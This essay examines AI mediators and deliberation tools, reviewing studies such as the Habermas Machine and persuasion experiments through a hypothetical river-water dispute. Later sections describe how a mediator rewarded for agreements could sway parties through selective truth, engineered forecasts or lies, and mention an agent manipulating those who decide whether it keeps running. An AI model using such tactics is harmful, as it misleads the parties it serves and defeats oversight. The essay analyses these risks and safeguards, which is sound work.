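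The first experiment, with 204 people, compared facilitators built on three models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. The second had 675 people and used only Gemini. Each group had three rounds in random order: one without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that mainly summarized, and one with a facilitator that looked for specific problems, such as a silent member or agreement without reasons.

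| Second experiment | No facilitator | Summarizing facilitator | Problem-spotting facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement (on a scale of 0 to 100) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Felt heard and understood (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from people per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in number of messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

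The differences in agreement were not statistically significant. Agreement had little room to improve, because the median group already agreed completely after a discussion without a facilitator. The AI systems also didn't get quieter members to say more relative to other members.

Yet when people compared the rounds at the end, they significantly preferred having a facilitator. Many said it had made the discussion more inclusive, and one said it "made sure everyone was heard". But right after each discussion, they had felt about equally heard with and without one. So people can give different answers when asked how a discussion went and which kind they prefer, and a company could truthfully advertise the more favorable result.

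The preference may still reflect a real benefit, since a summary can make a discussion easier to follow without changing who talks or what the group decides. People who said beforehand that they cared how the donations were decided were less likely to prefer the round without a facilitator (correlation −0.32). Those who preferred that round mostly said that their group had already agreed or that the AI got in the way.

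The facilitators also seem to have changed where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one. Charities received a third of their round's budget on average, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of a typical share. Neither facilitator was supposed to take sides. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the facilitators made members' proposed splits, including unusual ones, seem more reasonable by repeating them. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the result might not hold for other groups or charities.

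The satisfaction scores didn't reflect the shift, and could hardly have done so, because the participants didn't know what they would have decided without the AI and the charity that lost money wasn't in the chat. An AI mediator in the river dispute could have a similar effect if it began every summary with upstream's 89–11 proposal.

It is less clear whether people in a real resource conflict would also prefer an AI facilitator. The participants were giving away someone else's money, all had the same information, and often agreed from the start. Districts with their own water at stake might find a facilitator more useful than these groups did, or they might tolerate its interruptions less.

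### Asking parties about what they can judge

Downstream's negotiator is the best judge of whether the mediator passed on a message accurately, explained a proposal clearly or wasted time, but can't tell whether 11 units was the most that downstream could have got. A single satisfaction score mixes these judgments. A developer would learn more by asking the parties about what they saw themselves and assessing the terms separately.

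The answer also depends on when the developer asks. Researchers usually hand out questionnaires within minutes of the talks ending, when people know how the talks felt but haven't yet lived with the result. Downstream's farmers could give a better-informed answer after their first dry August on 11 units, although by then upstream may have planted crops that depend on the other 89.

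## What does AI-assisted deliberation show about aiming for endorsement?

People usually receive satisfaction questionnaires after the talks have ended. A mediator can also ask for approval of a draft and keep rewriting it until people endorse it. Researchers have tried this mainly in deliberation, where a group discusses a public question and nobody has to give up water or money.

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who in their reading thought rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. They designed it to write the statement a group would endorse most strongly, so it is a fairly pure test of aiming for endorsement.

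### From five opinions to one statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how the system works with groups of about five people. The members consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and never talk to each other directly. One round takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion, on average about 65 words long.
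2. An LLM reads all the opinions and writes many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second LLM, the *personalized reward model*, predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the candidates.
4. The system runs a simulated election, with the predicted rankings as ballots, to decide which candidates to show the group.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
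6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The system drafts new statements that take the critiques into account, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Both elections use the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins. If none does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method uses the strength of each win to decide. Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule that wouldn't let near-identical statements split the vote.

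### What the experiments found

In all, 5,734 people in the UK took part. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred, but they weren't professionals. Participants didn't critique the statements in this experiment. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time.

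The machine's statements were longer (about 126 words versus 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found them clearer, more informative and better at expressing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view or summarized the opinions fairly.

Three larger experiments, with 1,692 people, tested the full procedure. Group members chose the revised statement over the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. People might prefer a revision just because they worked on it, so in another experiment the system sometimes ignored the critiques. Groups ranked the statements higher when the system had used their critiques.

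Groups were also less divided afterwards. The researchers scored each group by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points. In the first of the three experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. The score didn't change when people only read and rated each other's opinions.

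The AI may not be solely responsible for this convergence. In an exploratory analysis, views converged in a similar way in the rounds where the human mediator's statement had won, so having someone draft a common text may matter more than whether an AI or a human drafts it.

The researchers then ran a citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the UK population, who met online for three one-hour sessions. Endorsement was about as high as before, and division fell again. For example, support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, though views on Brexit didn't move.

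### What happened to minority views

A system that aims for endorsement could please a majority of three people and ignore the other two. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place every opinion and every group statement on a scale from disagreeing to agreeing with the proposal under discussion. They then estimated how much the minority's opinions had influenced each statement's position on that scale.

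On average, the minority made up 29 percent of a group. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to its size, and 0.36 in the revised statements. The researchers think the first draft appealed to the majority, and the minority then used its critiques to push back. Opinion still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. Among rounds that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent and the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent.

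These weights are averages, so some groups may have ended up with a statement that ignored the minority. The scale also measures only how far a statement leans to one side, so a statement can score near the middle without mentioning the reason the minority cares about most.

### Three places to build in fairness

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) revisit the design in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* and ask where fairness could enter it. In the simulated election, the first LLM supplies the candidates, the second fills in the ballots, and the voting rule counts them. Each step can be unfair even if the other two work well.

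The original system rejected exact duplicates among the candidate statements but did nothing else to make them reflect the range of opinions. If the first LLM never writes a statement the dissenters could accept, no voting rule can select one.

The ballots are harder to check. When the second LLM misjudges what a member wants, it casts a vote the member wouldn't have cast. This is more likely for people who write in nonstandard English or have trouble putting their views into words. A newer model doesn't necessarily fix this. The small original reward model, trained on people's actual rankings, did better than the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro working from instructions alone. The 2026 paper suggests showing members their predicted rankings so that they can correct mistakes.

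The voting rule is the easiest part to change. In 2022, an earlier version of the system predicted how strongly each member would agree with each statement. The researchers tried several ways of combining these predictions, from weighting everyone's agreement equally to counting only the most dissatisfied member's. Such rules require comparing one person's strength of feeling with another's, as the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions in bargaining theory do, and they may reward people who exaggerate. The Schulze method uses only the order in which members rank the statements, so exaggerating enthusiasm doesn't help, but the method also doesn't protect a minority whose objections really are strong.

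### A guarantee for minorities

The Schulze method selects any statement that three of five members rank first, however much the other two dislike it. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, consider the method wrong for finding common ground. They want every minority to have some guaranteed influence in every group, not just on average.

They take their standard, the *proportional veto core*, from work that Hervé Moulin published in 1981. The core consists of the statements that no set of members can block. Members who make up a fraction t of the group can block a statement if the alternatives they all prefer to it are more than a fraction 1 − t of the list, so a smaller set needs more alternatives.

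In a group of five, one person can block a statement if they prefer more than 80 percent of the list to it. For two people who agree, the share must be more than 60 percent, for three more than 40, and for four more than 20. All five can block a statement if they all prefer even one other, so a statement in the core is always efficient.

Suppose a committee with three upstream members and two downstream members has to recommend who should use less water in a drought. An AI system drafts six statements. Statement A puts the whole cut on downstream users, and each later statement shifts another fifth of the cut to upstream users. The upstream members rank the statements from A to F, and the downstream members rank them in reverse.

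| Statement | Upstream's part of the cut | Statements the three upstream members prefer to it | Statements the two downstream members prefer to it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0 | 5 | Downstream |
| B | 20% | 1 | 4 | Downstream |
| C | 40% | 2 | 3 | Nobody |
| D | 60% | 3 | 2 | Upstream |
| E | 80% | 4 | 1 | Upstream |
| F | 100% | 5 | 0 | Upstream |

The Schulze method picks A, because three of the five members prefer it to every other statement. But the two downstream members can block any statement if they prefer at least four others to it, which rules out A and B. For the three upstream members the threshold is three, which rules out D, E and F and leaves only C.

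The committee could find C without any calculation if its members took turns striking out the remaining statement they like least. Upstream's members would remove F, E and D, and downstream's would remove A and B, whatever order they went in. Downstream still takes 60 percent of the cut under C, so the majority keeps more influence, and the rule protects the minority only from the outcomes it likes least.

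The result also depends heavily on which statements are on the list. Suppose the system had written six versions of A that nobody could tell apart, making 11 statements in all. Downstream would then prefer only five of the 11 to A, too few to block it. Upstream could block the other five, since the six versions of A make up 55 percent of the list. The Schulze method avoids this, because exact duplicates don't affect its result.

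Chooi and colleagues describe the opposite danger. Suppose an LLM produces 99 neutral statements that everyone sees as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. The Schulze method selects the insulting statement if a slight majority prefers it, but under the proportional veto core even a small minority can block it, because they prefer nearly every other statement. Chooi and colleagues accept that the people involved must find the source of the statements broadly acceptable, so the two sides in a real dispute might have to negotiate over that source first.

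Simulations tested the idea on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements far outside the core. Common-ground statements that LLMs wrote directly were usually close to the core, but they were worse when the LLM was poorly tuned to the population. The simulations can't show whether real minorities would feel better represented.

### Do AI summaries leave minorities out?

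General-purpose LLMs seem to treat minorities less well than the Habermas Machine did. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 3,000 Americans wrote opinions on ten public questions, 300 on each. Five LLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, summarized samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated one summary, including on how well it captured what they thought. The researchers trained a small model to predict such ratings and used it to score summaries written by 18 LLMs. These summaries tended to underrepresent minority views.

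The small model's scores correlated at about 0.48 with people's own judgments. That is much better than the roughly 0.20 reached by the best LLM judge the researchers tried, but it leaves plenty of room for error. Part of the gap may also be hard to avoid. If a summary gives each view space in proportion to its support, a rare view will get little, and the people who hold it will probably feel unrepresented.

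These LLMs wrote their summaries in one go, while the Habermas Machine gave the minority extra weight only after receiving critiques. An AI mediator that drafts a common position for thousands of farmers should therefore let them object to the draft.

It is unclear how well critiques would work with 1,000 people. The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten, finding common ground in each, and then combining the groups' statements in stages. People could check the result at every stage. But a minority of 10 percent would average one member per group, and its view could disappear in the first stage, before anyone noticed that 100 people shared it.

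Another proposal, *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), would make endorsement only one part of a draft's score. The draft would also gain points for covering both the main groups of opinion and the smaller ones, and lose points for leaving out important criticisms. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresents them, underrepresented groups would get extra challenges, and people would have to approve the final text. Because someone has to decide how much each part of the score counts, Zaghouani wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree on limits beforehand. The proposal is a blueprint for future tests and has no results yet.

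### Agreement without shared reasons

People can endorse the same text for different reasons. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that neither agreement nor polite, well-argued discussion shows that a group has reasoned together. He uses the Deliberative Reason Index, a measure from political science, to check whether differences in what people decide match differences in what they care about.

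Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "farmers need a predictable supply", and rank a few policies. For each pair of people, the researcher calculates the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between the two correlations. If two farmers rank the policies almost identically (0.9) but their ratings of the considerations are nearly unrelated (0.1), the gap is 0.8 and the pair scores −0.6. Two farmers who disagree about the policies as much as they disagree about the considerations score 1, because each can see how the other's conclusions follow from what the other cares about.

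Flechtner reviews 1,980 discussions, each among five LLM agents, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The discussions were comparable in quality to human deliberation, but the index rose only a little, and mainly on practical questions rather than ethically contested ones. The agents started with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies. Their views then moved further apart, while people's usually move closer together.

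The participants in these discussions were LLMs, so the findings don't show that people who use the Habermas Machine reason badly. Tessler and colleagues didn't measure shared reasoning, but their surveys provide some indirect evidence about it. People said their view hadn't changed in 60 percent of cases, and said the final group statement expressed their view best in 67 percent. So in at least a quarter of cases, people must have preferred the group's wording for a view they already held.

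That would be disappointing for a citizens' assembly, which is supposed to make people think, but it matters less for a treaty. India and Pakistan never agreed on why the Indus should be divided as it was, but the division lasted about 65 years. Shared reasons would help most when something happens that the agreement doesn't cover, because the parties then have to work out what it was meant to achieve.

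### Is consensus the right goal?

Other critics object to the goal itself. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025) welcomes AI as a possible help to deliberation but warns that a machine for generating consensus raises problems about what kind of agreement it produces and whose moral views it includes. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* makes a more detailed case against the Habermas Machine. It argues that participants write and vote alone, so they never have to justify themselves to each other. The system combines their preferences, when deliberation should give people a chance to reconsider what they want. The process also can't end with a recognition that the two sides are irreconcilable.

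He adds that the designers misread Habermas, who he says requires people to be open to agreement when they start talking but not to reach it. Scholars dispute this interpretation too. *With Habermas against Habermas. Deliberation without Consensus* treats consensus as Habermas's real aim and criticizes him for it, because a complete consensus would end the ongoing process of justifying decisions.

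Aiming for endorsement may also reward the wrong things. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, support AI-assisted deliberation but point out that users may prefer validation to being challenged, and agreement to useful disagreement. A system trained on users' approval would learn to provide validation and agreement.

The designers' best reply is that common ground doesn't have to mean consensus. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues say a group statement could record where members agree and where they disagree, which gives them an agenda for the next discussion. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) go further in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, arguing that such statements should never be binding. They compare the statements to a compass, which helps a group find its way without fixing the route.

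Both replies work better for public debate than for a dispute over a river. The districts can't leave the question open, because water will flow into each canal next summer whether or not they agree. Without a deal, upstream gets 60 units, downstream gets 10, and the other 30 are lost to both. An AI mediator in this dispute therefore has a stronger reason to seek agreement than the Habermas Machine does. But Palomo Hernández's point still applies in one respect, because a mediator that counts every breakdown as its own failure will push parties to sign deals they would be right to refuse.

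### What carries over to a resource conflict

People can endorse a statement without giving up much. Both districts would endorse "Everyone along the river needs a reliable supply", but they would still disagree over all 25 disputed units. The participants in the Habermas Machine experiments had no personal stake in the wording, and even in the study where groups divided real donations, the money wasn't theirs. The system's designers ask whether people would still take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

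Parties also have more reason to lie when water is at stake. The Habermas Machine relies on people writing what they really think, and a person discussing the voting age has little reason not to. Upstream has a strong incentive to rank anything below 85 units as unacceptable, even if it would accept less. The Schulze method doesn't count how strongly upstream claims to feel, but it can't detect a false ranking.

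The Habermas Machine can also choose a statement over a member's objection, but a mediator needs both districts to agree. The system only compares drafts with each other, so a district could rank a draft first and still refuse to sign it. To adapt the method, a developer could add "no deal" to the list and discard every draft that either district ranks below it. The remaining drafts would be acceptable to both districts, but the system would still need a way to choose among them.

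Suppose the parties are choosing from a list of the 26 whole-number divisions from 65–35 to 90–10. Under the proportional veto core, each of the two parties can block a division if it prefers more than half the list to that division. Upstream blocks everything that gives it less than 77 units, and downstream blocks everything that gives upstream more than 78, including upstream's opening offer of 89–11. Only 77–23 and 78–22 remain.

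This result is as fragile as the committee's. If upstream got ten more divisions onto the list, from 91–9 to 100–0, the surviving divisions would be 82–18 and 83–17, even though downstream would never sign any of the ten. If each resident counted equally, and downstream had four times as many people who all wanted more water, only 70–30 would survive. A rule for protecting minorities doesn't determine whether a district of 20,000 people is a minority or an equal partner.

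The cycle of drafting, criticism and revision should transfer more easily. The two districts need agreed wording on how to measure the flow, who may inspect the gates and what counts as a drought, and both could gain from a text that answers their objections. The same method could collect critiques from farmers and from the fishing village, who won't be at the talks. Tessler and colleagues think AI mediation might serve as the first phase of a negotiation over a document, with existing methods used for the details of higher-stakes agreements.

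They also warn that a system seeking endorsement from a large group may produce short, bland statements. In a water agreement, vague wording can win approval because each side reads it in its own favor. Suppose both districts endorse "a fair share for each district in dry years". The mediator could privately ask each district how many units it expects to receive if the river falls to 60. If upstream says 45 and downstream says 25, they have endorsed the same wording but expect ten more units in total than the river can supply.

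## Can consent be trusted when the mediator can sway the parties?

When a district signs an agreement, it shows that it thinks the deal is better than no deal. The signature is weaker evidence of the deal's merits if the district got that idea from the mediator. All mediators *sway* the parties to some extent, meaning they change what the parties believe, want or will accept, and much of this is useful. But an AI mediator that interviews both sides, writes every draft and answers questions at any hour has many more chances to sway them than a person who meets them for two afternoons.

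### How a mediator can move the terms

Upstream gets 60 units without a deal, but downstream's canal can carry only 35, so the acceptable divisions that waste no water run from 65–35 to 90–10. Within that range, a mediator can move up to 25 units, a quarter of the river, from one district to the other without giving either a reason to refuse.

The simplest way for a mediator to sway the parties is to choose what to propose. If the first draft gives upstream 85 units, the districts will probably argue about whether it should be 83 or 87, and if it gives upstream 70, about whether it should be 68 or 72.

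The order in which the mediator raises issues can also affect what the parties agree to. Suppose upstream wants downstream's consent to a new reservoir, and downstream cares most about having water in August. If they discuss both together, downstream can trade its consent for August water. If the mediator puts the reservoir first to build goodwill, downstream may concede it and have nothing left to trade when they discuss August water.

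Private talks give the mediator another way to sway the parties. If upstream has admitted that 75 units would be painful but possible, the mediator can't repeat this without permission. It can still tell downstream that upstream's farmers are angry, or that upstream seems keen to settle. Both may be true, but downstream will ask for more if it hears that upstream seems keen to settle.

The mediator can do the most damage when it describes the no-deal outcome, because the parties compare every offer with that outcome. Downstream would get 10 units without an agreement. Suppose the mediator tells it about the driest summer on record, when only 5 units reached its canal, and doesn't mention the other summers. Downstream then expects only 5 units without an agreement, so it accepts an offer of 7.

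Downstream values each unit at 2, so it thinks it has gained 4 when it has lost 6. It would have gained only 2 from the 89–11 deal, so it may well be happier with the deal that harms it. Upstream gets 93 units, more than it could get from any deal downstream would accept if it knew the facts.

### Honest persuasion, selective truth and deception

Lowering a party's expectations is sometimes justified. If downstream had misread its records and expected 15 units without a deal, a mediator who showed it the right figures would be helping it. This is *honest persuasion*: giving someone evidence and reasons that the mediator finds convincing, including any that count against what the mediator is arguing for.

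*Deception* means trying to make someone believe something the mediator thinks is false, for example by inventing a forecast of 5 units. *Selective truth* means saying only true things, but choosing them for their effect on the party's decision. The story about the driest summer, for example, misleads downstream as badly as the invented forecast would, and this is harder to prove.

Mediators have to leave some things out because they must keep both sides' secrets. One test of an omission is whether a party could fairly complain if it later learned what the mediator had left out and why. Downstream could complain about the missing summers. It would have less reason to complain that the mediator kept upstream's limit secret, since the mediator kept downstream's limit secret too.

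### When should a party believe the mediator?

Parties can partly protect themselves by doubting what the mediator tells them. Kydd (2003) used game theory in *Which Side Are You On?* to work out when a mediator's warnings are believable.

A version of his argument applies to the river. Suppose upstream thinks there is a 70 percent chance that downstream will sign for 11 units, and a 30 percent chance that downstream's voters will reject anything under 21. If upstream offers 21 units, it is sure to gain 19. If it offers 11, it has a 70 percent chance of gaining 29, which is worth 20.3 on average. Upstream therefore offers 11, and the talks fail 30 percent of the time.

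A mediator with good information about the voters could prevent most of these failures by warning upstream when 11 units won't be enough. But if the mediator cares only about agreement, it has a reason to give the warning every time, because its information might be wrong and an offer of 21 always succeeds. Upstream knows this, so it ignores the warning and offers 11.

This mediator has no preference about who gets the water, so neutrality doesn't solve the problem. However, Upstream could believe warnings from a mediator that also wanted it to keep its water, because that mediator would say so if 11 units were likely to be enough.

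Kydd illustrates this with two cases. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent word to Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but they didn't believe it from a mediator who sympathized with Britain. In 1999 Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, accepted NATO's terms after Russia, which was friendly to Serbia, warned him to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. The cases differ in many other ways, and Kydd notes a rival account of Milosevic's decision in which that threat mattered little.

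An AI mediator known to be rewarded for agreements would have Haig's problem with both sides, who would have reason to doubt even its sincere warnings. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues build on Kydd's model and argue that mediators can also be credible when they have something to lose by deceiving the parties, for instance because a free press might expose them. Regular outside audits could similarly deter the company behind an AI mediator from deception.

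### Persuading someone who knows what you want

Doubting the mediator doesn't always protect a party, even one that reasons perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows this, and knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report all results honestly, but can choose which investigation to run.

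If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, a perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the people it implicates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows how the investigation works but has no better evidence.

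A mediator could do the same with a forecast. Suppose upstream offers downstream 7 units. Without a deal, downstream has a 30 percent chance of getting 5 and a 70 percent chance of getting 10. That averages 8.5, so downstream should refuse. The mediator then commissions a forecast that, out of every 100 cases, gives a warning in all 30 where downstream would get 5 and in 20 of the 70 where it would get 10. After a warning, downstream expects an average of 7 units without a deal, so it has no reason to refuse the offer.

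Downstream signs in 50 cases out of 100, compared with 30 if the forecast were perfect. In 20 of those 50 cases, it accepts 7 units when it would otherwise have got 10. The mediator never lies, and may even publish the forecast's error rate. Downstream could avoid these losses only by getting better evidence of its own.

### Keeping a secret to prevent a fight

Controlling information can also help the parties. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models conflicts in which each side is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength.

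Suppose two armed groups dispute land worth 100, and fighting would destroy 30 of that value. A strong group would get 63 by fighting a weak one, and 35 by fighting another strong one. So it will accept half the land, worth 50, only if it thinks its opponent is weak with a probability of at most about 54 percent. If 60 percent of groups are weak, a strong group that knows nothing else about its opponent will prefer to fight.

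In the model, each group tells the mediator its strength in private. If one is strong and the other weak, the mediator sometimes proposes more land for the strong group and sometimes an equal split. It also proposes equal splits to groups of the same strength, so a strong group offered an equal split can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. If the mediator gets the frequencies right, the group will think it likely enough that its opponent is strong, and will accept.

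Weak groups can admit their weakness because the other side won't always find out. To discourage weak groups from pretending to be strong, the mediator sometimes has to walk away when both sides claim to be strong, even though it could have found a peaceful deal.

Hörner and colleagues prove that such a mediator prevents as many conflicts as an arbitrator who can enforce decisions. It can also prevent more conflicts than simple direct talks, especially when fighting would be very destructive or the groups are very unsure of each other's strength.

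Kydd objected to earlier theories of this kind because the mediator in them is "really an automaton". A human mediator who wants peace will find it hard to abandon a deal within reach. An AI mediator is an automaton, so its developer could make it keep a commitment to abandon one. But a developer who is paid for each agreement may not want to.

This secrecy is easier to defend than the misleading forecast because the mediator can explain the whole policy at the start, and the groups can then decide whether to take part.

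### Why rewards can favor changing the parties

A system rewarded for agreements can get more of them by finding better deals or by changing what the parties will accept. In the river dispute, it can't find better deals once no water is wasted. After that, it can make agreement more likely mainly by swaying the parties.

An AI mediator can learn to sway the parties without anyone intending it, because training by trial and error makes it more likely to send whatever messages tend to come before a reward, including exaggerated warnings about dry summers.

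Some developers already train mediators in roughly this way. *ProMediConv* (2026) describes a mediator for legal disputes that first learns to predict which strategy a mediator used at each point in a conversation. It then practices in simulated disputes, where feedback from another AI system steers it towards successful mediation. This training doesn't show that the mediator learned to manipulate anyone.

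In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model rewarded only for its economic results progressed from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion. It was representing one side, so persuasion was part of its job, but a mediator rewarded when the parties sign an agreement might learn the same skills.

Rewarding satisfaction creates a similar problem, since the misled downstream district was happier with 7 units than it would have been with 11.

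*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) analyzes a similar incentive in systems that select social media posts. Such a system can have a reason to change users' opinions if its posts affect those opinions and the changes affect its reward. The paper suggests rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Likewise, a developer could rate a deal by how well it meets what the parties wanted before the talks.

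But parties are supposed to learn things during mediation. If downstream discovers that repairing its canal would save more water than the amount in dispute, its original demands are a poor guide to a good deal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) discusses how hard it is to choose any standard of success when people's preferences may change for legitimate reasons. The problem is easier for beliefs than for wants, because river records can show whether downstream's estimate of 5 units is wrong.

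A system that aims for fairness may also have reason to deceive. Suppose it rates a 75–25 split as fair, while upstream insists on 85 units. It could secure that split by falsely telling upstream that downstream will reject anything below 25. Upstream would sign, gain 15 units and probably never find out, but it would have agreed only because of a lie. If the system was wrong about what is fair, the lie would also have kept upstream, the party most likely to point out the error, from doing so.

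A fairness score that relies on the parties' own estimates can also reward a system for changing their beliefs. At 89–11, upstream's true gain is 29 and downstream's is 2. If downstream comes to believe it would get nothing without a deal, its gain appears to be 22, and the same division of water looks almost equal.

### How persuasive are LLMs?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them. The table shows how much more opinions shifted than after a chat about something non-political.

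| Persuader | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they produce. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

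Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt it had lied or made things up. A downstream negotiator might well miss a wrong figure for the river's flow if it were one of 37 claims.

Signing an agreement is an action, and people don't always act on a change of opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured behavior directly, through outcomes such as petitions and donations. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI system raised donations by an average of 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

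AI persuasion can have a much smaller effect in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much.

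One likely reason is that the quiet chatbot had few chances to persuade, since basic income never came up with four in ten of its users. A mediator would have more chances, because the parties come to discuss the same issue it might sway them on. The larger figure is therefore probably the better guide to mediation.

This estimate may still be too high for a real water dispute, because the people in these studies lost nothing by changing their minds, while farmers know their river and have a living to protect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

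But parties may be less on guard with a mediator than with someone who openly argues for a side. In Parisi and colleagues' experiment with charity donations, people trusted the process more under the same conditions in which the AI facilitators shifted the money.

### When several AI systems join the conversation

AI systems can also influence a group without trying to persuade it. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of people and AI agents describe an abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, participants wrote a description, then saw a random partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers measured how alike the descriptions had become by the end.

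| AI agents in the group | Similarity of final descriptions, compared with all-human groups |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8.0% higher |
| 33.3% | 23.1% lower |
| 50% | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | About 4% higher |

The groups with the fewest and the most agents both converged well, but on different descriptions. Groups with few agents settled on people's descriptions, which tended to compare the shape to something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit. When there were many agents, groups listed triangles and squares instead. When agents made up at least a third of the group, people moved towards the agents' wording more than the agents moved towards people's.

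The agents had an advantage because their descriptions were similar from the start and changed less. People at first resisted wording from partners they thought were AI, but gradually adopted it as it became the norm.

Two districts in a dispute over water have to agree on how to describe their problem, for example as a drought or as a broken promise. If the mediator and both sides' advisers all run on the same model, they may all produce the same description, and the districts may mistake this for independent agreement.

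### Safeguards and their weaknesses

A developer could start by disclosing what the system aims for and what it was rewarded for in training, so that parties could be more skeptical of its warnings. But the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example knows what the prosecutor wants and still convicts twice as many people as are guilty. Telling people they are dealing with an AI may not help much either, since earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labeling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

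Open records would let outsiders compare what the system told each district, and they might notice that it told the downstream district about only one summer. But if everyone could read the private talks, the parties would say much less in them, and the method described by Hörner and colleagues would stop working. Kim, in *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI*, argues that the confidentiality of mediation makes settlement possible. An auditor sworn to secrecy could read the records instead, but would find it easier to spot a false statement than an omission.

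Downstream could get its own forecast from an independent adviser, if it could afford one. AI advisers are cheap, but they can cause problems too. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys complain that AI tools make disputes harder to settle by giving clients unrealistic expectations and inaccurate or irrelevant case law. These attorneys have a stake in the issue, since they also complain that clients second-guess them more often. Still, if one AI adviser convinces upstream to demand at least 80 units and another convinces downstream to demand at least 25, the demands will total 105 units from a river that yields 100. Kim also warns that parties who put settlement proposals into outside AI tools may expose confidential information.

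The most direct way to protect the misled district would be to check the parties' beliefs before they sign. Someone other than the mediator would ask each party what it expects to get without a deal and compare the answer with the records. If the downstream district said 5 units, the signing would stop because that figure doesn't match the records.

The check works only for beliefs that someone can verify and discuss openly. If downstream wrongly thinks that upstream will never go below 89 units, nobody can correct that belief without revealing upstream's secret. The check also can't show whether the mediator has changed what downstream wants, and a mediator might coach the parties to give the right answers. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) face a similar difficulty in *Resourced Authority* with their scheme for letting people decide whether an AI agent may keep running. They say the central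 open problem is that the agent could manipulate those people.

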